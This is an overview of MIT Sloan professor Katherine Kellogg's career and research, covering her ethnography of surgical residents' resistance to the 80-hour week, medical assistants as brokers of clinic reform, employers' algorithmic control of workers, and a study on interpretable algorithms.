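# Katherine C. Kellogg: career and research on work, professions and technology

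## Training and career at MIT Sloan

Katherine C. Kellogg, who goes by Kate, is a scholar of organizations at the MIT Sloan School of Management. She studies how people at work, particularly professionals such as surgeons, adopt or resist changes to the way they do their jobs. She became known for her research on surgical trainees in the years when a new rule limited them to eighty hours of work a week. She now studies artificial intelligence. According to her MIT Sloan faculty page, *Katherine C. Kellogg*, she helps organizations and their staff develop and use predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data; generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request; and agentic AI, which carries out many steps of a workflow on its own. She also works on workflow redesign and workforce planning, as she and her colleague Rama Ramakrishnan wrote in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation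 vs. augmentation* in October 2026.

Kellogg is the David J. McGrath jr (1959) Professor of Management and Innovation, a chair she has held since 2017, according to her curriculum vitae (Kellogg, 2021). She is also a Professor of Business Administration. *Kate Kellogg*, an undated MIT tribute, gives her title as Sloan Distinguished Professor in Management, but her current faculty page lists the McGrath chair.

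### From pre-medical student to doctoral student

Kellogg first planned to become a doctor. She was a pre-medical student at Dartmouth College, where she earned a BA in biology modified with psychology in 1988, and she worked in hospitals for a couple of summers. In a 2012 MIT News profile, *A different operating procedure*, she said she dropped the plan because she needed more time for reflection than a life in medicine allowed. She liked writing and wondered whether she could do something else connected with health care.

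Kellogg spent a decade in business before her doctorate, much of it close to medicine. From 1988 to 1990 she was an associate consultant at Bain & Company in Boston, where she advised biotechnology firms, and in 1992 she completed an MBA at Harvard Business School. She then spent two years at the American Red Cross in the Baltimore-Washington region as vice president for donor recruitment and marketing, overseeing the supply of blood donors. She wanted more analytical work, but five years passed before she began her doctorate: four as a manager at Health Advances, a consulting firm in Wellesley, Massachusetts, and one, 1998 to 1999, as a research associate at Harvard Business School.

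Kellogg began a research fellowship at MIT Sloan in 1999 and received her PhD in Organization Studies there in 2005. Lotte Bailyn, a professor of management at the school, supervised her. The proposal for her dissertation, *Challenging Operations: Changing Identities, Interactions, and Institutions in a Surgical Teaching Hospital*, won a prize in 2004 in a competition for doctoral students run by the journal *Organization Science* and its publisher, INFORMS.

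Kellogg earned her PhD at MIT, according to her curriculum vitae and her MIT Sloan faculty biography, and her MBA at Harvard. Some descriptions wrongly give her a Harvard doctorate. The year she spent on the staff of Harvard Business School just before her doctorate may have contributed to the error.

### Organization studies and ethnography

Researchers in organization studies examine how people in firms, hospitals and public agencies work together, and why they so often depart from the rules or the organization chart. They draw on sociology, psychology and anthropology. They might ask who defers to whom on a hospital ward, or why a policy that senior managers have announced never changes anything on the night shift.

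Questions like these are hard to answer with a survey because people may not notice their own routines or may not want to report them. Kellogg's main method is ethnography, the long, direct observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews. For her dissertation, she put on scrubs and went on rounds with surgeons. The research took more than two years, and she had to be in the hospital every night between six and eleven, when she could watch the surgical shifts change.

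Kellogg, an ethnographer, told MIT News that she tries to spend enough time in a setting to understand where people are coming from, and that hospital life came to feel like "the most natural thing in the world" to her. That familiarity helps during fieldwork, but a researcher who has absorbed a group's assumptions may stop noticing them. After leaving the field, Kellogg said, she has to step back, criticize what she saw, and tell both sides of the story. Ethnography is good at showing how a change takes hold or fails, but much weaker at showing how often either happens, because one person can follow only a few sites. Readers also depend heavily on that person's notes and judgment.

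### *Life in the Trading Zone*

While still a doctoral student, Kellogg also studied an interactive marketing company with Wanda Orlikowski and JoAnne Yates of MIT Sloan. They presented the work at the Academy of Management's 2002 conference and published it in *Organization Science* in 2006 as *Life in the Trading Zone*. They started from an idea then common among management writers, that firms were replacing fixed routines and chains of command with what the writers called post-bureaucratic work, in which the product is mostly information, operations change fast, several groups share authority, and it is often unclear who answers for what. In a stable hierarchy, a manager or a rulebook can settle who does what and when. The three researchers wanted to know what people do instead when conditions change too quickly for that.

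The company organized its work into projects that brought together people from different occupational backgrounds. *Enacting New Ways of Organizing* (Kellogg, Orlikowski and Yates, 2003), a working paper on an interactive marketing company, apparently the same one, sorts daily activity into four kinds of practice: negotiating agreements, designing and building at the same time, coordinating across internal boundaries, and collaborating with clients. The 2006 article concentrates on the boundaries inside the company. Its title borrows the term "trading zone" from the historian of science Peter Galison, who used it for settings in which groups with different training exchange work without having to agree on everything it means.

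Staff at the company coordinated through a set of habits. They made their work visible, so that colleagues in other specialties could see what was under way, and legible, so that those colleagues could make some sense of it. They also kept revising their contributions and aligning them with everyone else's. People can work this way without mastering each other's craft. For example, a programmer who can see and read a designer's unfinished draft can start building on it at once and adjust when the draft changes. Kellogg, Orlikowski and Yates argued that by repeating these practices, the staff themselves produced a structure of coordination that helped them adapt, work fast and learn.

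The arrangement did not end conflicts over jurisdiction, that is, over which group has the right to decide a piece of work. *Life in the Trading Zone* also reports that the practices often put speed ahead of quality and suppressed differences between the groups. People misinterpreted or lost their grasp of one another's work, redid work, and felt time pressure. The benefits and drawbacks probably have the same cause. Building on a colleague's draft without first discussing it saves time, but a misunderstanding may then go unnoticed until somebody has to redo the work.

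The study covered only one marketing company, so it cannot show how common any of this was. It does count against the hope that flatter organizations end struggles over turf, because these persisted among people who coordinated willingly every day. The Academy of Management's division for organizational communication and information systems gave the article its award for best published paper in 2006. Kellogg's hospital research also examined what happens when a new way of working cuts across the lines between groups, but in a very different setting, with a steep hierarchy and long-settled routines.

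### Posts and teaching

MIT Sloan appointed Kellogg assistant professor in 2005, the year she received her doctorate. She became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2015. According to MIT News, her 2011 book *Challenging Operations*, based on her hospital research, helped her win tenure. Her title at the time was Mitsui Career Development Associate Professor in Contemporary Technology, though technology was not yet her main subject. She was starting to study clinics where junior staff took over tasks that doctors had controlled, and her work on algorithms came later.

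Kellogg was a visiting scholar at London Business School in 2008 and 2009 and at Stanford University in 2017 and 2018. At Stanford she was in both the Graduate School of Business and Management Science and Engineering.

After her promotion to associate professor, Kellogg took on several administrative roles at the school. She co-directed its healthcare initiative from 2013 to 2015, and from 2014 to 2017 she was faculty director of the MBA program and chaired its committee. She also headed the doctoral program in organization studies from 2012 to 2015 and again from 2018 to 2020. In 2020 she became head of her own faculty group, Work and Organization Studies. Her curriculum vitae from August 2021 lists her as still in that post, but her current faculty biography lists only her professorships, so she may have left the post since.

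Kellogg's main course has been Organizational Processes, which she began teaching to MBA students in 2005. She headed the course from 2011 to 2015 and resumed that role in 2018. She has also taught the team project in the MBA core since she joined the faculty. In May 2021 MIT Sloan announced that she had won the Jamieson Prize, the school's award for excellence in teaching.

Her standing outside MIT spans management research and sociology. She joined the editorial board of *Organization Science* in 2008 and that of *Administrative Science Quarterly*, another leading journal on organizations, in 2014. She chaired the American Sociological Association's committee for the Max Weber Award in 2013 and 2016. She has also published with surgeons in surgical journals, which is unusual for a professor of management and is a result of where she did her fieldwork.

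### Doctoral students as co-authors

By August 2021 Kellogg had served on eleven dissertation committees, five as chair and six as second reader. She lists at least one joint paper or manuscript with every student whose committee she chaired, and none with the other six.

The earliest of these collaborations was with Julia DiBenigno. In 2014, two years before DiBenigno finished a dissertation on mental health care in the Army, the two published an article on how people in different occupations collaborate in a US hospital. They emphasized demographic traits that cut across the occupations and "dyadic toolkits", the resources a pair of colleagues can draw on in dealing with each other. In 2016, the article won the W. Richard Scott Award, which a section of the American Sociological Association gives for an outstanding paper.

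Emily Truelove's 2019 dissertation was about professional work in an established firm in the age of social media. Her 2016 article with Kellogg concerns occupations that must develop technology together while power shifts between them. It applies the radical flank effect, an idea from the study of social movements, in which the presence of radicals changes how others treat moderates on the same side, sometimes to the moderates' advantage.

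Kellogg published two articles in 2020 with Jenna Myers, whose 2021 dissertation was on worker voice and representation in the digital age. In one, they and two other co-authors study how people acquire new skills when traditional expertise is losing its value. In the other, they compare how four US states organized large-scale workforce development. Summer Jackson also finished in 2021, with a dissertation on inequality in organizations. Her paper with Kellogg is about people who try to win resources for disadvantaged groups and run into tensions with the people they are trying to help. *Organization Science* had provisionally accepted it by August 2021. Raquel Kessinger was still working on a dissertation about algorithmic evaluation, and she and Kellogg had a manuscript on the same subject under review.

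Among the students for whom Kellogg was second reader, Arvind Karunakaran had interests close to her own. His 2018 dissertation examined how professions coordinate after technology and institutions change. Matt Beane's 2017 dissertation was about robotic surgery and the rule-bending needed to make it work. These subjects were similar to those of the students whose committees she chaired. Her joint papers with the students she chaired seem to have come from the years of close work on one project that chairing involves.

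In MIT's tribute, students say that Kellogg guided them through choosing a committee and the review process, edited their papers, and passed on articles and openings that fitted their interests. She told them about the bad stretches in her own research. She also helped students plan their research around pregnancy and maternity leave, and one who fell seriously ill early in her studies largely credits Kellogg's support for her later success. A tribute contains only praise, so it is weak evidence on its own. The order of names on the joint papers is stronger evidence. In this field the first author is usually the one who led the work, and the student's name comes first on all but one of the papers and manuscripts that Kellogg had produced with these five students by 2021.

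## Why surgeons resisted shorter hours for trainees

Surgical residents are doctors who have finished medical school and are training in surgery at a hospital. Before 2003, those in the United States usually worked 100 to 120 hours a week. Campaigners for patient safety and residents' rights pressed for a limit, and in 2002 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education announced one of eighty hours a week. It took effect in July 2003, and residency programs that ignored it could lose their accreditation.

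Many residents opposed the rule, even though their pay stayed the same and they badly needed the rest. Kellogg told MIT News that they worked 36-hour shifts and often fell asleep while she was observing them. In the rule's first year, interns (first-year residents) kept to the limit in only 33 percent of general surgery programs, according to a study cited in *Operating Room* (Kellogg 2009).

Kellogg followed the reform from 2002 to 2004 at three teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent, Bayshore and Calhoun. All three set up similar programs to cut residents' hours, but only Advent changed how its residents worked. *Operating Room* compares Advent with Bayshore. Both began their programs in July 2002, a year early, and Kellogg observed them for fifteen months, at first spending at least twenty hours a week at each. *Making the Cut* (Kellogg 2012) compares Advent with Calhoun, which began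 its program in July 2003. It relies mainly on 59 interviews with 30 chief residents and interns, nearly all of whom she interviewed before the program and again a year later.

### The evening handover

Residents worked in small, strictly ranked teams. Chiefs, in their fifth year, planned each patient's care. Seniors, in their second to fourth years, dealt with the more complicated problems. Interns did what residents called scut work, routine tasks such as paperwork for new patients and checks on people just out of surgery. An intern's normal day ran from 4 a.m. to 9 p.m. Interns stayed until they had finished their routine work instead of passing it on to the resident covering the night. Before leaving, they met that resident to warn them about very sick patients.

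The new programs added a night team, the night float, which relieved everyone else of most nights on call. That alone brought chiefs and seniors down from about 100 hours a week to 80, but interns only from 120 to 100. To reach 80, interns had to go home by 7 p.m. and come back at 6 a.m., so the programs required them to hand their unfinished routine work to the night float at 6 p.m. Senior residents on the night float were supposed to take over this work.

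The resistance depended partly on who benefited from the change. Chief and senior residents got a shorter week whether or not interns handed over any work. Kellogg found that they didn't mind having fewer nights on call but objected to the handovers, which gave them more work so that interns could have less. A senior on the night float would have to do work he had left behind when he was promoted, at the request of someone junior to him. Staff surgeons, the fully trained surgeons who taught the residents, got no reduction in hours and expected to have to talk to more people about each patient.

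Surgeons also admired the "iron man", who could endure anything, trusted nobody else with his patients and practically lived in the hospital, so an intern who handed over unfinished work at the end of a shift looked weak. The defenders of the old system, as Kellogg calls them, also made two serious arguments, that details get lost when one resident takes over from another and that surgeons learn by being there when a patient gets worse. The first worry was reasonable. At Bayshore, an intern asked the night float to "draw labs", meaning a test for one patient with a colon infection. The night float thought he meant the newly admitted patients, and the infected patient went without the test.

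Interns at Advent and Bayshore tried handing over work when the programs began, but soon stopped. Seniors on the night float turned up long after six, hurried through the patient list and rolled their eyes at requests. Other residents gossiped to the staff surgeons about interns who tried to hand over work, and several surgeons told Kellogg that they then spent less time teaching those interns in the operating room. Residents needed the surgeons' good opinion to get further training and jobs. Interns who stayed late got rewards. One defender at Advent told Kellogg that he had let a male intern who ignored the new rules remove a spleen, an operation that residents normally do in their third or fourth year.

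### How reformers won at Advent

Before the new system began, 12 of the 28 chief and senior residents Kellogg interviewed at Advent supported it, as did 11 of the 17 at Bayshore. Supporters included many of the women, men whose partners expected them to help at home, and residents who liked caring for patients outside the operating room. Bayshore had the larger share of supporters, so a shortage of them cannot explain why reform failed there.

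At both hospitals these reformers met over lunch, in hallways and in the rooms set aside for residents on call. They told stories about defying the "old school" and worked out answers to its arguments. Sociologists who study protest use the term "free spaces" for places where people can organize out of sight of their opponents, such as the black churches of the civil rights movement. About five months into the programs, the reformers persuaded the directors of surgery to restate the rule, and interns began handing over work again. Seniors on the night float responded by "forgetting" to do the work.

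From then on the two hospitals took different paths. Kellogg's explanation is that no intern could change the handover alone, because the night float had to accept the work, the chief had to tolerate small mistakes, and the senior on the day shift had to take on some of the intern's tasks. Friends who ate lunch together usually came from different teams, so they could not settle any of this. Supporters of the change needed what Kellogg calls a relational space, a setting at work where they can meet and try new practices. It must isolate them from people who defend the old practices, give them time to talk about more than the immediate work, and include someone from every position that has to change.

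At Advent, afternoon rounds, the daily team meetings held sometime between 5 and 7 p.m. to review each patient's care, could serve as a relational space. Advent's teams met in private and took time to talk, and the chief, the senior, the intern and usually the night float all came. Bayshore's teams kept to patient updates and met in the residents' lounge, where residents from other teams were working at the computers. Usually only the chief or the senior joined the intern. Even at Advent, rounds became a relational space only in months when the rota happened to put only reformers on a team.

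The difference showed in how teams handled patients' notes. An intern who arrived at 6 a.m. had no time to write the notes before surgery. At Advent, the night float offered to write them, and the chief agreed that the intern could write them later in the day if the night had been busy. A night float at Bayshore made the same offer to an intern, but the team never discussed it. When she could not finish the notes one night, the intern blamed himself for failing to do his own job, and the chief blamed him too.

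Kellogg took detailed notes on 31 meetings of all-reformer teams at Advent. Residents worked together to identify problems with the new division of work in 61 percent of the meetings and negotiated solutions in 55 percent. People offered help across ranks in 84 percent. She recorded none of this in 22 such meetings at Bayshore. She argues that Advent's reformers came to trust that each rank would do its part. They also began to see their roles differently, with chiefs as "coaches" instead of "commanders".

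That trust kept the reformers going when handovers failed. Interns kept handing over work that defenders left undone, and staff surgeons grew angry as missed tests upset their operating schedules. Reformer chiefs could point to their own teams, where handovers had worked. They proposed giving one of the night posts to an intern instead of the rotating seniors who resisted most. The surgeons refused at first but agreed ten and a half months after the program began. Interns then passed on routine work in 91 percent of the 35 handovers that Kellogg tracked, compared with none of 20 before the program. At Bayshore the figure was zero both times. Reformers there had suggested the same staffing change but stopped pressing for it when the surgeons resisted.

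The change of staff probably did much to settle the matter. An intern could now pass work to another intern without offending anyone's sense of rank, and a senior who still refused such work would have stood out. Kellogg (2011), in *Hot Lights and Cold Steel*, gives such arrangements more importance. She compares an elite teaching hospital from her own fieldwork, apparently Advent, with published studies of two similar hospitals, one from the 1970s and one from the 1990s. She argues that cultural tools, such as new arguments and identities, help people with little power to see an old practice as unfair. To change it, they also need political tools, such as systems for staffing, accountability and evaluation, which let them coordinate and fight without ruining their careers. Staffing is the clearest example at Advent. Accountability there was weak because the directors kept no time sheets,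 fearing that the accrediting council might ask to see them.

### How defenders won at Calhoun

Calhoun had relational spaces too, and its reformers used them to organize. Of the 16 chiefs and interns Kellogg interviewed there, 13 favored reform at the start, compared with 10 of 14 at Advent. The reform coalition included men and women, and defenders at both hospitals tried to split it by gender.

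Surgeons who defended long hours used what Kellogg calls status-based countertactics. They described handing over work and accepting help as feminine, in a profession where women had lower status than men, and called men who did so "weak" or "girls". At Advent, they stopped inviting persistent male reformers to the gym and denied them special teaching, but let men who backed down rejoin the group.

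Kellogg argues that male reformers gave way at Calhoun but not at Advent because Calhoun's men already felt more threatened. By chance, three of Calhoun's eight chiefs that year were women, but only one of Advent's seven was. Calhoun's women also behaved more like its high-status men. They wore the same surgical caps, gave their interns nicknames and told stories of ordering a staff surgeon to move over in the operating room. "This year is a strange year; the women are taking over," one male chief said. All seven male reformers at Calhoun expressed concern about seeming feminine, compared with none of the six at Advent.

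Calhoun's male chiefs then changed sides. The most vocal male reformer switched his vote for a teaching award so that, as he told the other chiefs by email, "the women wouldn't win". Male interns stopped handing over work and came in on Saturdays even when female chiefs told them not to. Several admitted that they stayed late doing paperwork to protect their reputations.

Female interns followed the new system under female chiefs and the old one under male chiefs. This supports Kellogg's explanation, since if interns had decided that handovers were bad for patients, the women would presumably have stopped under every chief. By the end of the year, only the three female chiefs still used the new practices consistently. They made up 19 percent of the people she interviewed at Calhoun, down from 81 percent. At Advent, the share had risen from 71 to 100 percent. Calhoun's residents falsified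 their time sheets to hide what had happened, and one intern told Kellogg, "I would be a fool to report Calhoun and ruin my own training."

### The book and the limits of three cases

*Challenging Operations* covers all three hospitals together. The first half describes life at 120 hours a week, including a chapter on an intern's day. The second half follows the conflict as each side organizes against the other. The book also recommends ways to carry out reforms. According to Kellogg's CV, it won two awards from the American Sociological Association in 2012: the Max Weber Best Book Award, from the section on organizations, occupations and work, and the Sociology of Law Best Book Award.

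Brayden King (2012), reviewing the book in *Contemporary Sociology*, connected it with a long line of research on authority in medical settings. King wrote that hospitals rely on authority as much as any other organization, because patients depend on doctors and nurses to divide complex tasks smoothly. This view helps explain why a rule about hours caused so much trouble. The rule changed who could ask whom to do what, and so disturbed the ranking that hospitals use to get work done.

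Three hospitals are a thin basis for claims about causes. Advent is the only success, and both comparisons depend on it.

| Hospital | Relational spaces | Existing threat to men's status | Handover changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advent | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| Bayshore | No | Not assessed | No |
| Calhoun | Yes | Strong | No |

Reform failed at Calhoun even though reformers there had relational spaces. The claim that reform fails without them rests on Bayshore alone, and Bayshore may have failed for another reason. Women made up 39 percent of Bayshore's residents and 26 percent of Advent's. In *Operating Room*, Kellogg treats this as a reason to expect easier change at Bayshore, because women were more open to the reform. Given what happened at Calhoun, the higher share of women could equally be a reason to expect a backlash from men. Knowing how many of Bayshore's five chiefs were women would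 help settle this.

Kellogg acknowledges that she could not rule out differences in personality, social skill or hidden power between the hospitals. She also built her explanations from the cases they explain, so researchers would need to test those explanations elsewhere. She could not show that Advent's change lasted, because her year of observation ended about six weeks after the surgeons gave in.

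The best evidence for relational spaces comes from comparing teams within Advent. The hospital assigned residents to teams at random before the year began, and Kellogg saw reformers attempt change during afternoon rounds in all-reformer teams but not in mixed ones. Both kinds of team shared Advent's culture and prestige, so these cannot easily explain the difference. The comparison is good evidence that people experiment more freely when their opponents are absent, but weaker evidence that such spaces decide whether a whole hospital changes.

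### Whether shorter hours helped

Kellogg's fieldwork mostly examines whether hospitals carried out the rule, not whether shorter hours improve care or training. Chiefs at Advent who had once opposed the reform told her that patients had not suffered, apart from delays to minor tests. They had little reason to praise the reform, but this was only their impression. She wrote that she could not measure the effect of residents' hours because too many people look after each surgical patient. She also cites a 2004 study in which cutting residents' hours in intensive care units significantly reduced medical errors.

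Kellogg helped a group of surgeons gather firmer evidence by studying one academic surgery program before the change and a year after it. *The Impact of the 80-Hour Resident Workweek on Surgical Residents and Attending Surgeons* (Hutter, Kellogg and colleagues, 2006) reports that residents' average score for emotional exhaustion on a standard burnout questionnaire fell from 29.1 (high) to 23.1 (medium). There was no statistically significant change in the quality of patient care, residents' operating experience or their exam scores. Staff surgeons thought their own lives had become somewhat worse. The benefit to residents is fairly clear, but a single program is too small to rule out modest effects on patients.

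Later randomized trials tested looser rules on shifts. Bilimoria and colleagues (2016), in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, assigned 117 general surgery programs to either the standard rules or flexible ones that waived the usual limits on shift length and rest between shifts. Death or serious complications affected 9.1 percent of patients under the flexible rules and 9.0 percent under the standard ones. Residents were about equally satisfied with their education, though those on flexible rules more often said that their hours harmed their lives outside work. Silber and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, ran a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programs and found that patient mortality was no worse under flexible rules. Every program in both trials kept the eighty-hour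 weekly average, so the results cannot settle whether the old 120-hour week was more dangerous for patients.

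## From clinic staff to workplace algorithms

The surgical residents fought over a rule that changed their own hours. Kellogg's next studies of reform also asked who carries a reform through when the professionals it targets are reluctant. She found that the outcome could depend on lower-paid clinic staff, whose work the reformers had not set out to change. Software had a secondary role in the later of these studies, and by 2020 she was asking who gains and who loses control when an employer introduces it.

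### Go-betweens in community health centers

Professions often fight over tasks, but Kellogg (2014), in *Brokerage Professions and Implementing Reform in an Age of Experts*, describes a task that no profession wants. She compared two community health centers carrying out a reform related to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. She found that professionals may avoid new work if it requires information outside their expertise, clashes with their idea of their profession, or seems dirty or unimportant.

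Medical-legal partnerships show how such gaps can open. According to the Geiger Gibson Program at George Washington University, they bring a lawyer or paralegal into a patient's care team to deal with social needs that affect health. If a damp apartment makes a child's asthma worse, the doctor may not know what to ask about the lease, and the lawyer may not know which symptoms matter. Somebody has to find out both, although neither profession is trained to do so.

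Lower-status workers can fill the gap by acting as brokers, or go-betweens. They can connect the two sides by passing on information, translating what each means and trying to change what each wants, or they can buffer the sides from each other. In the asthma case, a buffering broker would collect the facts about the lease herself and give the lawyer only what he needs, leaving the doctor's routine unchanged. Kellogg argues that buffering works better when the new task is a problem that neither profession has a clear way to define. Workers who buffer well can take over the work between the two professions and become a profession themselves.

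Staff in *Life in the Trading Zone* coordinated by showing one another their unfinished work, but in the health centers it helped to spare the experts from dealing with one another's work. Two centers are too few to show how often that holds, and the argument covers only ill-defined tasks. The argument does explain why asking professionals to communicate more can fail, since they may not want to learn what the other side knows.

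People in different occupations can sometimes work together without a go-between. In a 2014 article on a hospital, Kellogg and Julia DiBenigno stress traits such as age or background, which can give people in different jobs something in common when they cut across occupations. *Administrative Science Quarterly* later chose the article for an editors' collection on group diversity and performance, according to Kellogg's curriculum vitae.

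### Medical assistants and doctors

In *Subordinate Activation Tactics* (2018, in print 2019), Kellogg compared the primary care departments of two US hospitals, which she calls River and Harbor. The hospitals had the same parent organization, and each received a $750,000 grant to become a "patient-centered medical home", in which the primary care doctor coordinates a patient's treatment and the staff look out for overdue care. Managers wanted doctors to adopt nine practices, including standard procedures for vaccination, screening for depression, and booking mammograms before the patient left the building. Kellogg observed the departments for 27 months, starting in October 2012, three months before managers began the reform.

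Most of the doctors thought the reforms had merit but disliked what they meant day to day. One doctor at Harbor called standardization "cookbook medicine". They also had little to lose by refusing, because neither patients nor regulators were demanding the changes. The medical directors could not easily insist, since their fellow doctors had elected them and could remove them.

For most of 2013, managers at both hospitals tried to persuade the doctors directly. Each department's doctors helped to design one new process, then resisted a second. Managers also brought supporters of the reform together in separate meetings, the kind of relational space that had helped the surgical residents at Advent. The meetings didn't help here because the supporters came from different care teams, and in the clinic each depended on colleagues who had not attended. On average, only 6 percent of doctors at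 each hospital used each of the reform's nine practices in a given month.

River's managers then turned to the medical assistants, who fetched patients from the waiting room, weighed them and took their blood pressure. Sociologists call such workers semi-professionals because they are trained but have less status and autonomy than full professionals. River's assistants earned about $18 an hour, and most were Black or Hispanic women without a college degree. They still had some informal power. Each worked regularly for three or four doctors, who relied on her to keep patients moving. She also knew what the other doctors on the team were doing and saw patients before the doctors did.

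From November 2013, River's managers let the assistants meet by themselves at the start of staff meetings. The managers told them that prompting doctors would improve patients' care, and stopped moving them between areas to cover staff shortages, which the assistants had complained about. Average use of the new practices rose to 30 percent. Most assistants were now willing to press their doctors, but only five of the fifteen, all highly skilled, had much success with the harder reforms. Some of these five would persuade one doctor to try a practice and then mention it to the next.

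In July 2014, managers began giving all the assistants what Kellogg calls positional tools, which use a subordinate's place in the work to make a change less threatening to a professional. For example, the electronic medical record flagged patients due for a colonoscopy but missed exceptions that doctors had typed as ordinary text. Managers gave the assistants a sheet of common exceptions so they could check a flag before raising it. A purple form then reminded the doctor during the visit. Patients taking opioids now had to sign an agreement, and assistants learned a short script about the new rules. They used it before the doctor came in, which spared the doctor some of the arguing.

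Managers also encouraged the assistants to start with one doctor and use that doctor's example to persuade the others. This worked especially well when the first doctor was a known holdout. "No way!" one doctor remembered saying when her assistant told her who had started using shared notes for depression screening. "So then, of course, I had to do it." Average use at River reached 65 percent in the last six months. It was lowest, at 25 percent, for getting patients to name someone to make medical decisions for them, and highest, at 86 percent, for diabetes testing during visits.

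Harbor's managers kept trying to win over the doctors. They got the doctors to try short meetings with the assistants before each clinic, but the assistants did not do the preparation because nobody had given them a reason to care. Managers then began counting the meetings without defining them, and assistants ticked the box for any conversation about a patient. The sheets recorded many meetings, but doctors and assistants told Kellogg privately that they were not holding them. Use of the nine practices fell to 1 percent. Even diabetes testing, Harbor's early success, dropped from 46 to 5 percent.

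The comparison is fairly strong because the two departments had similar staff and the same reforms, and Harbor had more grant money per patient. Use at River also rose after each change of tactics, although some of the increase may have come from doctors getting used to the reforms. Leadership is harder to rule out as an explanation. River's operations director got the idea from working in community health, where assistants had a bigger role, and she may have been better at managing assistants in other ways too.

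The percentages are based on what doctors and assistants reported in meetings and interviews. The hospitals' computers did not record the practices, and although Kellogg could see a doctor order a test, she could not tell when a doctor had skipped one that was due. The results also cover what doctors did, not whether their patients were healthier.

### Six forms of algorithmic control

River's software could flag a patient, but for many of the reforms doctors acted on the flag only after an assistant had checked it and brought it to them, so the software gave the assistants some influence. *Algorithms at Work* (2020), which Kellogg wrote with Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, both at Stanford, examines how employers in other workplaces use software to direct and judge their staff. The article reviews existing research in fields from management to law and computer science. It was a finalist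 for the Academy of Management's best article award in 2021.

Most earlier researchers in management and economics had studied how algorithms help firms make decisions, coordinate and learn. Kellogg and colleagues started instead from labor process theory, which treats work as a struggle over control between managers, who try to get more value out of people's labor, and workers, who defend their autonomy. In 1979 the economist Richard Edwards had called the workplace "contested terrain" and divided an employer's control into direction, evaluation and discipline. An assembly line directs people by setting their pace, and a company rulebook directs them by specifying the procedure. Algorithmic control is an employer's use of software for the same three purposes. Kellogg and colleagues identified two mechanisms for each purpose, and the table applies these to the work of Uber drivers as researchers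 described it in the 2010s.

| Purpose | Mechanism | What it involves | For an Uber driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Recommending | Prompting workers toward the decision the employer prefers | Advice to rest when braking and acceleration look erratic |
| Direction | Restricting | Limiting the information and choices workers have | No view of the destination before accepting a ride |
| Evaluation | Recording | Collecting detailed data on behavior, often in real time | A log of location, canceled trips and refused requests |
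| Evaluation | Rating | Scoring performance or predicting it | An average of passengers' scores |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removing weak performers quickly and finding substitutes | Deactivation when ratings or acceptance rates fall too low |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Giving compliant workers better pay or opportunities, often at once | More work and higher pay for following assignments |

The mechanisms are more powerful together. A driver who can't see the destination can't tell whether a trip is worth taking, but the platform may remove him if he refuses too many trips.

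Employers have always monitored and rewarded workers, but Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ from the assembly line and the rulebook because they can cover more of what workers do, respond instantly, involve outsiders such as customers, and make it hard to see how they reach a result. A worker who thinks a rule has treated her unfairly can ask a supervisor for an exception. Algorithms can also remove the supervisor, so a freelancer whose account is closed automatically may have nobody to ask.

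Salaried workers can run into the same problem. The review describes a telecommunications company that gave its salespeople a model's recommendations about which customers to pursue. The salespeople could not see the reasons for the recommendations, which often contradicted their own judgment, and their pay depended on commission. They pretended to follow the advice, and the company eventually fired many of them.

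Kellogg and colleagues call resistance to algorithmic control "algoactivism", and pretending to comply is one form of it. Workers also organize through online platforms and argue publicly that the systems should be fair, accountable and transparent. Some take legal action over privacy, surveillance, discrimination or data ownership. On one social media platform, low-paid content reviewers shared and published guidelines that the company had tried to obscure. Resistance can also make things worse. When US airport security workers tried to avoid being noticed, their managers increased surveillance.

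Employers also need go-betweens to explain an algorithm's output and persuade others to use it. The review calls this algorithmic brokerage, drawing on Kellogg's health-center study. The job is often more awkward than a medical assistant's, because the broker may be asking colleagues to accept closer control over themselves. Brokers can also act independently, as in one police organization where management created intelligence officers to bring police work into line with a predictive system, and the officers began steering that work by their own interpretations.

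A review like this can show that employers use a mechanism and how it works, but not how common it is or how much difference it makes. In discussing biased recommendations, Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that the studies lack comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, so it is often unclear whether the new process is worse than the old one. A biased algorithm may, for example, have replaced a more biased manager. Many of the examples also come from platforms whose workers are contractors, who can be dropped more easily than employees of a hospital or bank.

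The theory leads its users to look for harm. The three researchers partly recognize this, and they also report evidence of benefits to workers. Some Uber drivers felt that the system gave them autonomy because they could make choices at each stage of the work. Among three platforms offering similar small online tasks, one left workers competing and constantly on call, while another ran more like an assembly line and let them choose their hours more freely. At a digital marketing agency that Kellogg studied with Raquel Kessinger, managers built personal relationships with employees whose work an algorithm recorded, which reduced stress and encouraged learning. How an employer runs the system seems to matter a great deal, and one cannot predict how workers will fare from the table alone.

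### Whether people decide better with an algorithm they understand

Giving people algorithms they can interpret may lead them to make worse decisions, according to a field experiment by Kellogg, Timothy DeStefano, Michael Menietti and Luca Vendraminelli. The result is discouraging for the idea of easing workers' resentment of opaque algorithms by giving them ones they can understand, though the experiment tested only part of that idea. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* is dated October 2022, and MIT Sloan's *Research & Publications* page, which includes work from 2026, still lists it as a working paper.

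The result makes sense because someone who can follow an algorithm's reasoning can also find reasons to overrule it, and overruling it improves a decision only if the person is right more often than the algorithm. Doctors in the River and Harbor study knew something about the rules in their software but did not always agree with them. "I don't agree with the guidelines built into the system," one at Harbor told Kellogg. River's doctors came to accept the colonoscopy flags, without any change to the software, after an assistant had checked the flags against a list of exceptions.

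None of this is a good argument for withholding explanations from workers. The experiment concerns how well people decide with an algorithm's help, but a driver facing deactivation over a rating needs to know what the rating measures so that he can dispute a mistake. He could still be owed an explanation even if explanations made algorithm-assisted decisions slightly worse.

### Who does the work of a new tool

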